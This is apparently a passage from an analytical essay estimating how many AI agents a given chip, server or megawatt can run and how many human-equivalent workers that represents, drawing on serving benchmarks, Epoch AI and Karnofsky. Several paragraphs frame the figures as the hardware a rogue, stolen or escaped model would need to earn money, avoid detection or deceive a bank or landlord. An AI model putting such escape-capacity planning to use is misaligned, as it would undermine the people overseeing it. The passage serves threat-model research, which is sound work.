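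A lone agent loses less speed than the gap in memory speed suggests, because GPUs run far below their theoretical limit when they serve one user. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200s could read the active weights of GLM-5, another large open-weight model, about 3,000 times a second. The fastest result it lists with ordinary serving software on a comparable test was 181 tokens a second, and specialised software reached 340. Most of the time is spent starting and coordinating thousands of small steps for each token. Twenty tokens a second is slow but usable, and is more than a third of the speed NVIDIA measured for V4 Pro.

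For ordinary processors, reading is a worse problem than writing. When an agent opens a large body of code, the hardware can process thousands of tokens together, so its speed is limited by arithmetic, which ordinary processors do slowly. A 64,000-token input to V4 Pro takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A processor that sustained 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, again a round number for illustration, would need 20 minutes, while eight H200s at 40% utilisation would need about two seconds. On the ordinary processor, an agent that mainly reads files and program output would spend most of its time waiting.

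Choosing a smaller model lowers the minimum much further. V4 Flash fills 160 GB, less than a fifth of V4 Pro's size, and vLLM's standard setup for it uses half of a B200 server. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash matches Pro on reasoning tests if it can write more reasoning before it answers, so the extra tokens offset some of the hardware saving. Flash has less factual knowledge than Pro. It equals Pro on several agent tests but falls behind on the hardest ones, and those harder tasks would matter most to a rogue AI trying to earn money or avoid detection.

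Flash, a capable 2026 model, is small enough to run on desktop hardware. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, collects hobbyists' reports, not controlled tests, of running it on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and GPU. Two linked Sparks had space for about 2.46 million tokens of context, enough for four agents with half a million tokens each. Another user set the limit at a million tokens and had room for just under four requests at once. Flash also runs on a single Spark, but only with custom software, and one user describes that setup as suitable for a single person. Several users complain that the machines are very slow to read long inputs.

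The minimum hardware needed for a given level of ability is also falling. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of Flash, before its final stages of training, beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks. Willison lists V3.2 at 685 billion parameters and dates its release to December 2025, so DeepSeek matched it within five months with a model less than half the size. But the largest open-weight model had 1.6 trillion parameters in April 2026 and 2.8 trillion in July, so an AI using the best available weights would have needed more hardware in July than in April.

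### From one replica to a population

A server that draws 24 kilowatts fits in a small room, and many businesses could power it. The number of servers and the power needed for a whole population of agents depend on how many agents share each replica. If every agent needed a million tokens of context, an H200 server set up like NVIDIA's would hold three agents, and 100,000 agents would need about 33,000 servers and 500 MW. If 15,000 tokens were enough, the same server would have memory for about 200 agents, and 100,000 agents would need 500 servers and about 8 MW, provided the GPUs could keep up with that many agents at once.

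## Counting how many agents a chip and a megawatt can serve

Memory sets an upper limit on how many agents can share a replica. The practical number also depends on how fast each agent must work, because the chips divide their time among all of them. Two research companies, Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis, measured this in 2026 by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. Artificial Analysis found that Nvidia's GB300 rack served about 40 times as many agents per chip as an H200 server. The difference comes from both the chips and how engineers set them up.

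### Prefill and decode

Each request to a model has two phases. In prefill, the accelerators process the input and store the results in the KV cache. In decode, they generate the reply one token at a time.

According to SemiAnalysis, computation is the main limit on prefill, because accelerators can process many input tokens together. Decode depends heavily on memory, because each token has to wait for the one before it, and the accelerators have to read the active weights again each time.

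Suppose an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro has 27,000 tokens of context and writes a 150-token reply. Prefill takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which eight H200s at 40% utilisation complete in 0.8 seconds. Generating the reply requires less than 1% as much arithmetic but takes three seconds at 50 tokens a second.

An agent repeats this cycle many times. It writes a short instruction, such as a command to run a test, waits for the result, and then sends the model its entire history with the result added. If the KV cache still holds the history, the accelerators prefill only the new tokens. If another agent's cache has displaced it, they have to process the whole history again. Operators can avoid some of this repeated work by moving caches to a server's ordinary memory. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens from there took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing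 it took about 2.5 seconds.

Prefill and decode also interfere with each other. While a chip processes one agent's long input, the other agents on that chip wait for their next token. Quilici and colleagues report on a change to SGLang, an open-source program for running models, that forced it to do some decoding between pieces of prefill. Output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token of a reply grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Large installations can avoid the conflict by giving each phase its own group of accelerators. The most competitive Nvidia setups in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* all do this.

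### What limits the size of a batch

A batch is the group of agents whose next tokens the accelerators compute in the same step. With a dense model, the accelerators read no more weight data for a batch of 100 agents than for a batch of one.

Batching agents saves less at first with a mixture-of-experts model. V4 Pro needs about 25 GB of active weights for one token, but two agents will usually need different experts, so a small batch reads more than 25 GB per step. With hundreds of agents, nearly every expert is in use, and the hardware has to read almost the whole 893 GB model at each step. Eight H200s can read that much in about 23 milliseconds, or 43 times a second, and in the same time they can do the arithmetic for about 760 tokens. A batch of 760 therefore reads only 1.2 GB of weights per token, about a twentieth of what a lone agent needs. Beyond that size, arithmetic takes longer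 than reading the weights, and each additional agent slows the others.

An agent can generate more than 43 tokens a second despite the limit of 43 steps a second. Many operators use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. When the guesses are right, the agent gains several tokens from a single reading of the weights.

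An H200 server runs out of memory for contexts long before it runs out of arithmetic capacity. A batch of 760 agents with 27,000 tokens each would need a cache of about 20 million tokens. The H200 setup in Nvidia's published recipe has space for 3.1 million, enough for about 115 such agents. With so few agents, the chips spend most of each step reading weights and leave arithmetic capacity unused.

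### The trade between speed and total output

Adding agents to a batch increases total output but makes each agent slower. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut each GPU's output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

The number of agents falls even faster than the output, because each agent also uses a larger share of it. If all 5,900 tokens are output, one GPU serves 236 users at the slow end of the curve. At the fast end it serves fewer than one, so several GPUs must serve each user together. SemiAnalysis includes input tokens in some of its throughput figures, which would lower both counts, but the number of users would still fall roughly 300-fold.

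Smaller changes in speed also affect how many users a chip can serve. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* compares chips running an earlier Kimi model with a trillion parameters. A GB300 produced 13,066 tokens a second in total when each user received 49 tokens a second, and 7,869 when each user received 73. Making each user's session 50% faster therefore reduced total output by 40% and the number of users by 60%.

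A count of agents therefore means little without a speed for each agent. English-speaking adults rarely read faster than five or six words a second, so even 20 tokens (about 15 words) a second is fast for text that a person will read. Agents that work without supervision don't have to keep up with a reader, so their operator can run them at a low speed to get more total work from the same chips.

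### Artificial Analysis's count of agents

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how many agents a system can serve at a fixed speed. Its sessions come from agents fixing problems in public code repositories. Each session has up to 200 turns, and the input to each request ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of roughly 27,000. The median output is about 150 tokens, because most turns are short commands or edits.

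When the benchmark software replays these sessions, it pauses for as long as each tool would probably have taken instead of running the agents' tools. The pauses range from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds, with a median of about one second, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Replacing the tools with pauses makes the test fair between chips, but it leaves out the ordinary processors that would run the agents' programs.

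To find a system's limit, Artificial Analysis doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the most agents it can serve while still meeting the target. The easiest target for V4 Pro is 20 tokens a second. At least three quarters of requests have to reach that speed, and 95% have to receive their first token within ten seconds.

The table gives the results from the June 2026 launch. The per-megawatt figures come from *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's site about coding agents. NVIDIA published the per-GPU figures.

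| System | Agents per MW of accelerator power | Agents per GPU | Who configured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs | 61,354 | 57.5 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B300 | 21,053 | – | Nvidia |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | 2,594 | 1.4 | Artificial Analysis |

At 57.5 agents per GPU, one GB300 rack serves about 4,100 agents. A server of eight H200s serves 11.

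Artificial Analysis measured accelerator power during the test, so the megawatts in this table exclude power used by the rest of the site. Dividing the two columns gives about 0.94 kilowatts per GB300 and 0.54 kilowatts per H200. The H200 figure is about three quarters of the chip's 700-watt limit, which is plausible if it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

Artificial Analysis, which ran the benchmark, lists speed targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. Nvidia's technical post lists 30, 100 and 300, and labels its figures as results for 30, but a second Nvidia post about the same results gives the first two targets as 20 and 60. The results are therefore most likely for 20 tokens a second. If they are actually for 30, the systems could serve at least as many agents at 20, so the counts would, if anything, be too low.

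The difference in tuning is a bigger problem. Nvidia's engineers optimised the GB300 and B300 setups, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 and MI355X setups itself and warns that they may have more room to improve. The H200 result looks low for the hardware. Eleven agents with 27,000 tokens each need a cache of about 300,000 tokens, a tenth of what Nvidia's own H200 setup can hold. Even if all eleven had the longest context in the test, they would fill less than half of that capacity. The server was probably limited by something other than memory for contexts, most likely software that nobody had tuned for V4 Pro on this chip. Artificial Analysis saw setups for the model improve almost daily after its release.

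Newer results from this benchmark are harder to use for counting agents. Artificial Analysis now also tests Kimi K3, but it reports total tokens per second, including cached input, instead of the number of agents. With 27,000 tokens of input and 150 of output per request, more than 99% of the reported tokens would be input, most of it repeated from earlier turns.

### Longer sessions in AgentX

AgentX, the benchmark Quilici and colleagues published in August 2026, uses much longer contexts. They recorded coworkers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and selected 393 sessions. The median input in their tests of V4 Pro was 88,000 tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000. The median output was only 413 tokens.

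About 44% of the sessions also use sub-agents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task. A sub-agent begins with a fresh context, so the system has no cache to reuse and must prefill the whole input. Several sub-agents often start at once, which delays the first token for everyone.

Quilici and colleagues ran 384 simultaneous sessions of V4 Pro on one server of eight B300s, or 48 per GPU. If a B300 draws about as much power as a GB300, the AgentPerf result works out at only 20 agents per B300, even though its contexts are shorter. The two numbers measure different things because Quilici and colleagues increased the number of sessions and recorded the resulting speed, without requiring a minimum. Their sessions also have longer pauses, with a median of 3.84 seconds and a maximum of five minutes, and the software had two more months of improvement. Their AgentX result confirms that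 a server can hold dozens of long-context agents per chip, but not that each one runs at 20 tokens a second.

The 384 sessions almost exactly filled the server's GPU memory, which had space for about 43 million tokens of cache, or 112,000 per session. 91% of the input tokens were already in that cache. A server of eight B200s, which have less memory, held 22 million tokens and ran 196 sessions, also about 112,000 tokens per session. The B200 server's GPU memory supplied only 73% of the input tokens, and nearly 20% had to come from ordinary memory.

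The same arithmetic explains much of the H200's weakness. Eight B300s have about twice as much memory as eight H200s, but both servers must hold the same 893 GB of weights. That leaves about 1,400 GB for agents on the B300s and 235 GB on the H200s, a sixfold difference. The two setups also divide the model differently, which widens the gap further. Nvidia's H200 setup appears to keep a copy of every agent's cache on each GPU, while the B300 setup keeps each agent's cache on one GPU. The H200 server has space for 3.1 million tokens, enough for about 28 AgentX sessions. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s competed well on cost with newer chips when few agents were running. With more agents, the server had to move caches to ordinary memory, and the delays became unreasonable.

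A rack's fast links also let the operator spread one replica over 32 GPUs, instead of the eight in a single server. Each GPU then holds about 28 GB of weights instead of 112 GB, which leaves more space for caches. Each expert also serves agents from all 32 GPUs, so each read of its weights serves more agents. This is probably the main reason that a GB300 rack served nearly three times as many agents per megawatt as B300 servers, which use similar chips.

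On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar than racks did. Quilici and colleagues attribute this partly to the software that assigns requests to GPUs, which can become a bottleneck, and partly to a lack of tuned software for spreading M3 over many GPUs. With a model of that size, someone who had only ordinary servers would lose much less than the V4 Pro results suggest.

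NVIDIA claims that, for V4 Pro on AgentX, a GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 server. In AgentPerf, the difference in agents per megawatt was about 24 times. The two ratios aren't directly comparable because the workloads and the definitions of a megawatt differ, but the H200 is far behind in both.

For K3, Nvidia puts the difference at roughly 80 times. This is partly because older chips lack tuned software. Operators also have to split K3 across several H200 servers, and the links between servers are slower than those inside them. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X, running AMD's own software, beat the GB300 rack on performance per dollar for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds. A group that could not buy Nvidia's racks would therefore still have a practical way to run K3.

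### Agents per megawatt of facility power

A megawatt of facility power serves far fewer agents than a megawatt of accelerator power. The difference depends on the overheads, and reasonable estimates vary.

The fleet that Quilici and colleagues use draws about 2 kilowatts per chip. If that includes cooling, a megawatt runs 500 GB300s and serves about 29,000 agents. If it excludes cooling and the building has a PUE of 1.5, each chip needs 3 kilowatts and a megawatt serves about 19,000 agents. Applying Epoch AI's overheads for Nvidia's previous rack to the 0.94 kilowatts measured in AgentPerf gives 2.3 kilowatts per chip, or 25,000 agents per megawatt.

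An estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per H200 is reasonable only for a very efficient site, where a megawatt would serve 1,000 agents. In a small or old building, a server with eight H200s draws about 15 kilowatts, so at eleven agents per server, a megawatt would serve roughly 750.

These estimates leave out the computers that run the agents' tools. An agent that mostly edits text needs little extra hardware, but one that compiles large programs or runs simulations could need a lot.

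### Longer contexts, larger models and faster agents

The AgentPerf conditions are fairly easy because they combine a slow speed, moderate contexts and a model designed to need little cache. The table gives estimates of how the count for a GB300 would change if one condition became harder and the others stayed the same. The ends of each range assume 3 and 2 kilowatts of facility power per chip.

| Conditions | Agents per GB300 | Agents per MW of facility power |
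|---|---|---|
| AgentPerf: V4 Pro, 27,000 tokens of context, 20 tokens a second | 57.5 | 19,000–29,000 |
| A model of K3's size | about 27 | 9,000–14,000 |
| 60 tokens a second | 19 or fewer | 6,400–9,600 or fewer |
| 500,000 tokens of context | about 11 | 3,600–5,400 |
| A million tokens of context | about 5 | 1,800–2,700 |
| A conventional KV cache, 50 times as large | about 4 | 1,300–2,000 |

The estimate for K3 assumes that the number of agents is inversely proportional to the number of active parameters, which is 49 billion in V4 Pro and 104 billion in K3. This is optimistic for now, because engineers have had less time to tune software for K3. K3's weights also take up more of the rack's memory, but a rack has enough memory for this to matter little with short contexts.

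The table assumes that the rack's total output stays the same when agents work faster, so the rack can serve a third as many agents at three times the speed. SemiAnalysis's measurements show that total output falls as speed rises, so the true number is probably lower than 19.

The context estimates assume that a GB300 can cache about 5.4 million tokens per GPU, as Quilici and colleagues found for the B300, which has the same amount of memory. That is enough for 57.5 agents with up to 93,000 tokens each. Beyond that length, memory becomes the limit, and doubling the context halves the number of agents. A rack that spreads the weights over more GPUs could cache somewhat more tokens per GPU. But agents with long contexts also need more arithmetic for each token, so the extra memory would not always help.

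The last row matters most for closed models, whose developers do not publish their attention designs. If a closed model used a conventional design, an agent with 27,000 tokens of context would take as much memory as a V4 Pro agent with 1.35 million. This worst case is unlikely, because developers pay for the memory and so have a strong financial reason to shrink the cache. Still, the attention design is the largest source of uncertainty in applying the count to a stolen or escaped closed model.

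An operator can also serve more agents by having them summarise their history and start again with a short context, though they lose some detail each time. Agents that serve no customers could tolerate waits much longer than ten seconds for a first token. Quilici and colleagues note that very long-running agents are a practical use for settings that maximise output but lengthen delays. Past a certain point, however, adding agents slows all of them without increasing the total work the hardware does.

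### Vera Rubin and the claim of a thirtyfold gain

Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs, but with faster memory and more arithmetic capacity. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that the rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on V4 Pro. Nvidia measured this by running the AgentX sessions on its own hardware, and in early November 2026, more than two months later, it still listed the result as awaiting SemiAnalysis's review.

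Nvidia measured the thirtyfold gain at 160 tokens a second per user, eight times the lowest AgentPerf speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) examines results from the cloud company CoreWeave in which the gain grew with speed. Vera Rubin's output per megawatt was about twice that of a GB300 rack at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, about four times near 200, and 5.4 times at 300. The ratio is large at 300 because the GB300 can barely run that fast and serves very few users when it does. The same effect probably accounts for much of Nvidia's thirtyfold figure.

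Advertised efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. CoreWeave advertised ten times more tokens per megawatt from the new rack than from the previous generation. Ibarra and colleagues found that the baseline was 2025 results for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. A year of software improvements had since made the GB200 much faster.

The CoreWeave results also have weaknesses. SemiAnalysis had not verified them, and CoreWeave used a pre-production rack and DeepSeek R1, an older and smaller model. Each test was a single request with 8,000 tokens of input instead of a long session. Ibarra and colleagues expect agents with long contexts to benefit more from the new rack's memory, so a factor of two could be too low for those agents.

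Results from MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry body MLCommons, fall between the two claims. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that Vera Rubin led the tests of AI agents. According to the Russian news report *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* (ServerNews), preliminary results for K3, which MLCommons had not yet confirmed, showed more than ten times the throughput per watt of a GB300 rack at the same response speed.

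For slow agents, the most defensible estimate is that Vera Rubin racks would serve twice as many per megawatt as GB300 racks, or about 40,000 to 60,000 agents running V4 Pro. The 30-fold gain, which would raise the count to more than half a million, was measured at 160 tokens a second, while these agents run at 20.

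## Converting running agents into human-equivalent workers

The number of agents a site can run is a poor measure of how much work they do, because an agent may use most of its tokens on approaches that fail. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work in a day as one person, on tasks the AI can do. Researchers have estimated this amount from the computing power of the brain, from the speed of human thought, and from the number of tokens a model uses on tasks of known length. For the same hardware, the estimates differ by a factor of several hundred.

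### Brain computing power, thinking speed and task cost

The brain method estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does, then divides the available computing power by that number. Such estimates often multiply the number of connections between neurons by how often signals cross them and by the arithmetic needed to imitate each signal. Nobody knows the last quantity well. Epoch AI uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay uses 10¹⁴. That is a tenth of the central estimate in its source, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, but well within that report's margin of error.

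The method is hard to trust because a language model's arithmetic has no fixed relation to a brain's. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 30 tokens a second performs 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is 0.6% of Epoch AI's figure for one brain, although the model writes about 22 words a second.

The second method compares a model's token output with the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI assumes is about 380 words, or roughly 500 tokens, a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 240,000 tokens. The method assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought, but their relative worth varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

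The third method measures how many tokens a model uses to complete a task. METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. An eight-hour working day is therefore equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens. This is the best of the three methods because it counts completed tasks, but software tasks with clear instructions may be unusually well suited to AI.

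### One agent for one day

An agent writing 30 tokens a second produces about 2.6 million tokens in 24 hours. This equals a day's work for 0.3 to 3 people when estimated from the number of tokens each task takes, or about 11 people when estimated from human thinking speed. Some of the agent's advantage comes from running for all 24 hours, which is as long as three human working days.

Real agents generate less text than this because they have to wait for their tools. *Timely Machine* (2026), a paper on making models aware of time, adds up the time an agent spends generating text and calling tools. When tool calls take a large amount of time, the token count no longer shows how long a task took.

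The AgentPerf benchmark gives a rough idea of the loss. At 20 tokens a second, a typical 150-token reply takes 7.5 seconds to write, and a typical tool call takes another second. The agent may also wait up to ten seconds for its first token. Each turn therefore takes 8.5 to 18.5 seconds, so the agent writes 0.7 to 1.5 million tokens a day and does the work of 0.1 to 1.9 people by task cost. If DeepSeek V4 Pro needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5, a GB300 serving 57.5 of these agents would do the work of roughly 5 to 110 people.

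Slow tools reduce the work done per agent more than the work done per chip. While one agent waits five minutes for a test to finish, the accelerators can serve other agents, provided the waiting agent's context can be kept in memory or moved elsewhere. Total tokens are therefore a safer basis than the number of agents for estimating how many human workers the hardware can match.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

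*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 3 October 2025) applies these methods to a whole company. It estimates OpenAI's daily token output in two ways.

The first estimate starts with hardware. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total computing capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, based on press reports, with 44% of it, or 480,000, used for inference. At 5–30% utilisation, that inference hardware would perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so it needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. This gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

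The second approach starts with usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, come to 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that uses OpenAI's models directly might add a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

The table applies the conversions to this output and to the single agent. The brain figure for the single agent assumes 100 billion active parameters.

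| Conversion | Cost of one worker for a day | One agent at 30 tokens a second | OpenAI's inference hardware, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 11 workers | 79 million workers |
| Task cost, low end | 800,000 tokens | 3 workers | 24 million workers |
| Task cost, high end | 8 million tokens | 0.3 workers | 2.4 million workers |
| Brain computing power | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 24 hours | 0.006 workers | about 100,000 workers |

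Epoch AI combined thinking speed and task cost to estimate a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is only a rough guide.

Epoch AI describes the brain result as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the two figures, 100,000 and 7 million workers, differ only by a factor of 70. Part of that gap arises because the brain calculation gives each worker 24 hours of computing a day, while the token methods give each worker eight hours of work. On an eight-hour basis, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

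The inputs are also more than a year old. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's output had grown 4.6-fold and its models still needed as many tokens per task, the 7 million workers would have become 32 million. Either assumption could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and some of that fall could come from models that need fewer tokens.

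Epoch AI published a newer estimate in October 2026, which differs in measuring how many agents could run at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. They convert the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalents, then use serving benchmarks to estimate how many agents those could run. They arrive at 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

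This estimate covers the whole supply of chips rather than one company's, and it counts agents rather than workers. Li and Bye conclude that the agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

### Which tokens to count

A conversion can also be off by a factor of a hundred if it mixes the tokens a model writes with those it rereads. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, recorded 7.3 trillion tokens from agents and 1.4 trillion from people. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen.

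Epoch AI treats the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks as output tokens. It prices them at the output rate of $10 per million, so an hour's task costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If the task totals also include input tokens that the model reread, Epoch AI has divided OpenAI's output tokens by a total of input and output tokens, and the true number of workers is higher.

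A newer figure has the same problem. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* (2026), an essay on the electricity needed for AI labour, gives 7 to 30 million tokens for eight hours of analyst work by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. The work included building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. The token range comes from dividing the cost of the work, roughly $7 to $30, by an average price of about $1 per million tokens, which combines cheap cached input with expensive output.

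Counting both input and output, the analyst work took 30 to 125 times as many tokens as a person's thinking. Output makes up only about half a percent of the tokens in both AgentPerf and AgentX. Nobody has published the mix for the analyst sessions, but if it was similar, they included 35,000 to 150,000 tokens of output, which is less than the 240,000 in a day of human thought. The essay originally assumed about 140 million tokens per working day and cut this to about 12 million after a reader pointed out the spending data, which shows how little evidence there was for either number.

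### How many workers a training cluster could run

The older argument that a training cluster could run a vast population of its own model needs no data on usage. By the usual rules of thumb, a model with N active parameters takes 6 × N × D FLOP to train on D tokens and 2 × N to generate each token. Dividing the first by the second gives:

(6 × N × D) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D

In the time it took to train the model, the cluster can therefore generate three times as many tokens as the training data contained. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs more computation for each token but also needed a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time.

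For example, a cluster that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days could use it to generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 100, or 0.9 trillion a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker a day, that is 3.75 million workers. The calculation assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train. If utilisation falls from 40% to 10%, the cluster runs about 940,000 workers.

Estimates based on the tokens needed for a task are much smaller. If a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, the cluster runs 110,000 to 1.1 million human-equivalent workers at equal utilisation, and 28,000 to 280,000 at a quarter of that utilisation. The brain method gives only about 2,000 workers for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

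Reinforcement learning raises the multiplier slightly. Each token that the model generates and then trains on takes 8 × N FLOP, enough to generate four tokens later instead of three. Agents also have to process new input, which leaves less compute for output. In the AgentX test on a B300 server, about 9% of the input was missing from the GPUs' cache, so a typical request had up to 8,000 input tokens to process and 413 to write. If a training cluster ran such sessions, only about a twentieth of its new tokens would be output. This matters less for the thinking-speed conversion, because Epoch AI intends it to cover a person's reading as well as thinking and writing.

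### Why Karnofsky's population is so much larger

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay describes about 300 million AI copies running for a year. The cluster in the example could run 3.75 million workers for 100 days, which is equivalent to about a million for a year, so Karnofsky's population is about 300 times larger.

Two assumptions explain the difference. With 100 billion active parameters, the example's training run takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Karnofsky's 10³⁰ is about 56,000 times larger. But each of his copies uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 180 times the average of 5.6 × 10¹¹ used by a worker who gets 240,000 tokens a day from the smaller model. Dividing 56,000 by 180 gives about 300.

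The two methods agree much better for a training run as large as the one Karnofsky imagined. If a developer scaled the example up to 10³⁰ FLOP by increasing parameters and training tokens about 236-fold each, the model would have 24 trillion active parameters, and a worker with 240,000 tokens a day would need an average of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is close to Karnofsky's assumption, and the training compute would run about 240 million workers for a year. A real run would probably divide its compute differently between parameters and tokens, because this one would need 7,000 trillion training tokens. Karnofsky's population estimate depends mainly on a training run 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's, so it is of little use for judging the clusters of 2026.

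Other estimates of the first generation of human-level AIs range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of workers. Much of the disagreement is about how the compute needed to run a model changes as training runs grow. A training cluster 10,000 times larger can run 10,000 times as many workers if the compute per token stays the same, but only 100 times as many if developers spend the extra compute equally on larger models and more training data.

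The number of workers also depends on the human benchmark. Counting 10 tokens a second around the clock, or 864,000 tokens a day, as one worker gives less than a third as many workers as using Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed. Some estimates include only the developer's training cluster, while others include all the computing power the developer could rent. A rogue AI might have access to neither, so the cost of one worker is more useful in that case.

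### Why longer tasks need more tokens

Estimates based on METR's hour-long tasks may understate the cost of workers on long projects. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the length of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete each one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that longer tasks needed more tokens even in these most efficient runs, so wasted tokens alone do not explain the increase.

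The number of tokens a task needs follows a power law in the task's length, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, so a day's work takes the same number of tokens however long the tasks are. At 0.7, it needs about five times as many, so longer tasks use fewer tokens per hour of work. The fitted trend therefore doesn't show that long tasks need more tokens per worker.

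Other results from AISI do point that way. It says a minute's task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. A working week is 40 hours, so going from millions to billions implies an exponent of almost 1.9, well above the fitted range. If the fitted trend is right, these round numbers can't all be typical token counts.

AISI also measured how the token limit affected the length of the longest tasks that leading models could do with 80% reliability. On its cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. The limit per hour of human work rose from about 1.3 million tokens to 3.6 million. These figures are limits rather than average use, but they suggest that reliable work on longer tasks takes more tokens per worker.

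One of AISI's exercises, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 12 million tokens per eight-hour day of expert work, 50% more than the top of Epoch AI's range. At that rate, an agent writing 30 tokens a second would do the work of only 0.2 people. AISI also cites a software-rebuilding test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. If "weeks" means 15 working days, the model used up to 67 million tokens for each day of the engineer's work.

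Some of the increase comes from the agent rereading its history. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, found that raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the agent sends its whole history every time, it has sent 120,000 input tokens after 15 turns and 465,000 after 30, almost four times as many. Caching avoids most of the repeated arithmetic, so chip time rises less steeply than the token count.

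If each worker uses 12 million tokens per working day, the example training cluster would run 75,000 workers, or about 19,000 at a quarter of the utilisation. These worker counts are probably too low if AISI's token totals include much cached input. Newer models also solve some tasks with fewer tokens, although AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks.

### What the conversions leave out

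These numbers apply only to tasks that the model can do. Epoch AI points out that seven million digital workers could not take over seven million jobs, because most jobs include tasks that current systems can't do with any amount of inference. More computing power doesn't always help with a weakness. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Hiring more people can add a missing skill, but agents that run the same model have the same weights and so tend to lack the same skills.

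Reliability also affects how much computation useful work takes. An agent that succeeds half the time needs twice as many tokens per success as one that always succeeds, provided it can tell which attempts worked. It often can in software tasks, because it can run the program. AISI expects extra computation to help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works only 35% of the time if nobody catches the errors. A rogue AI might also get only one attempt at some tasks, such as deceiving a bank or a landlord.

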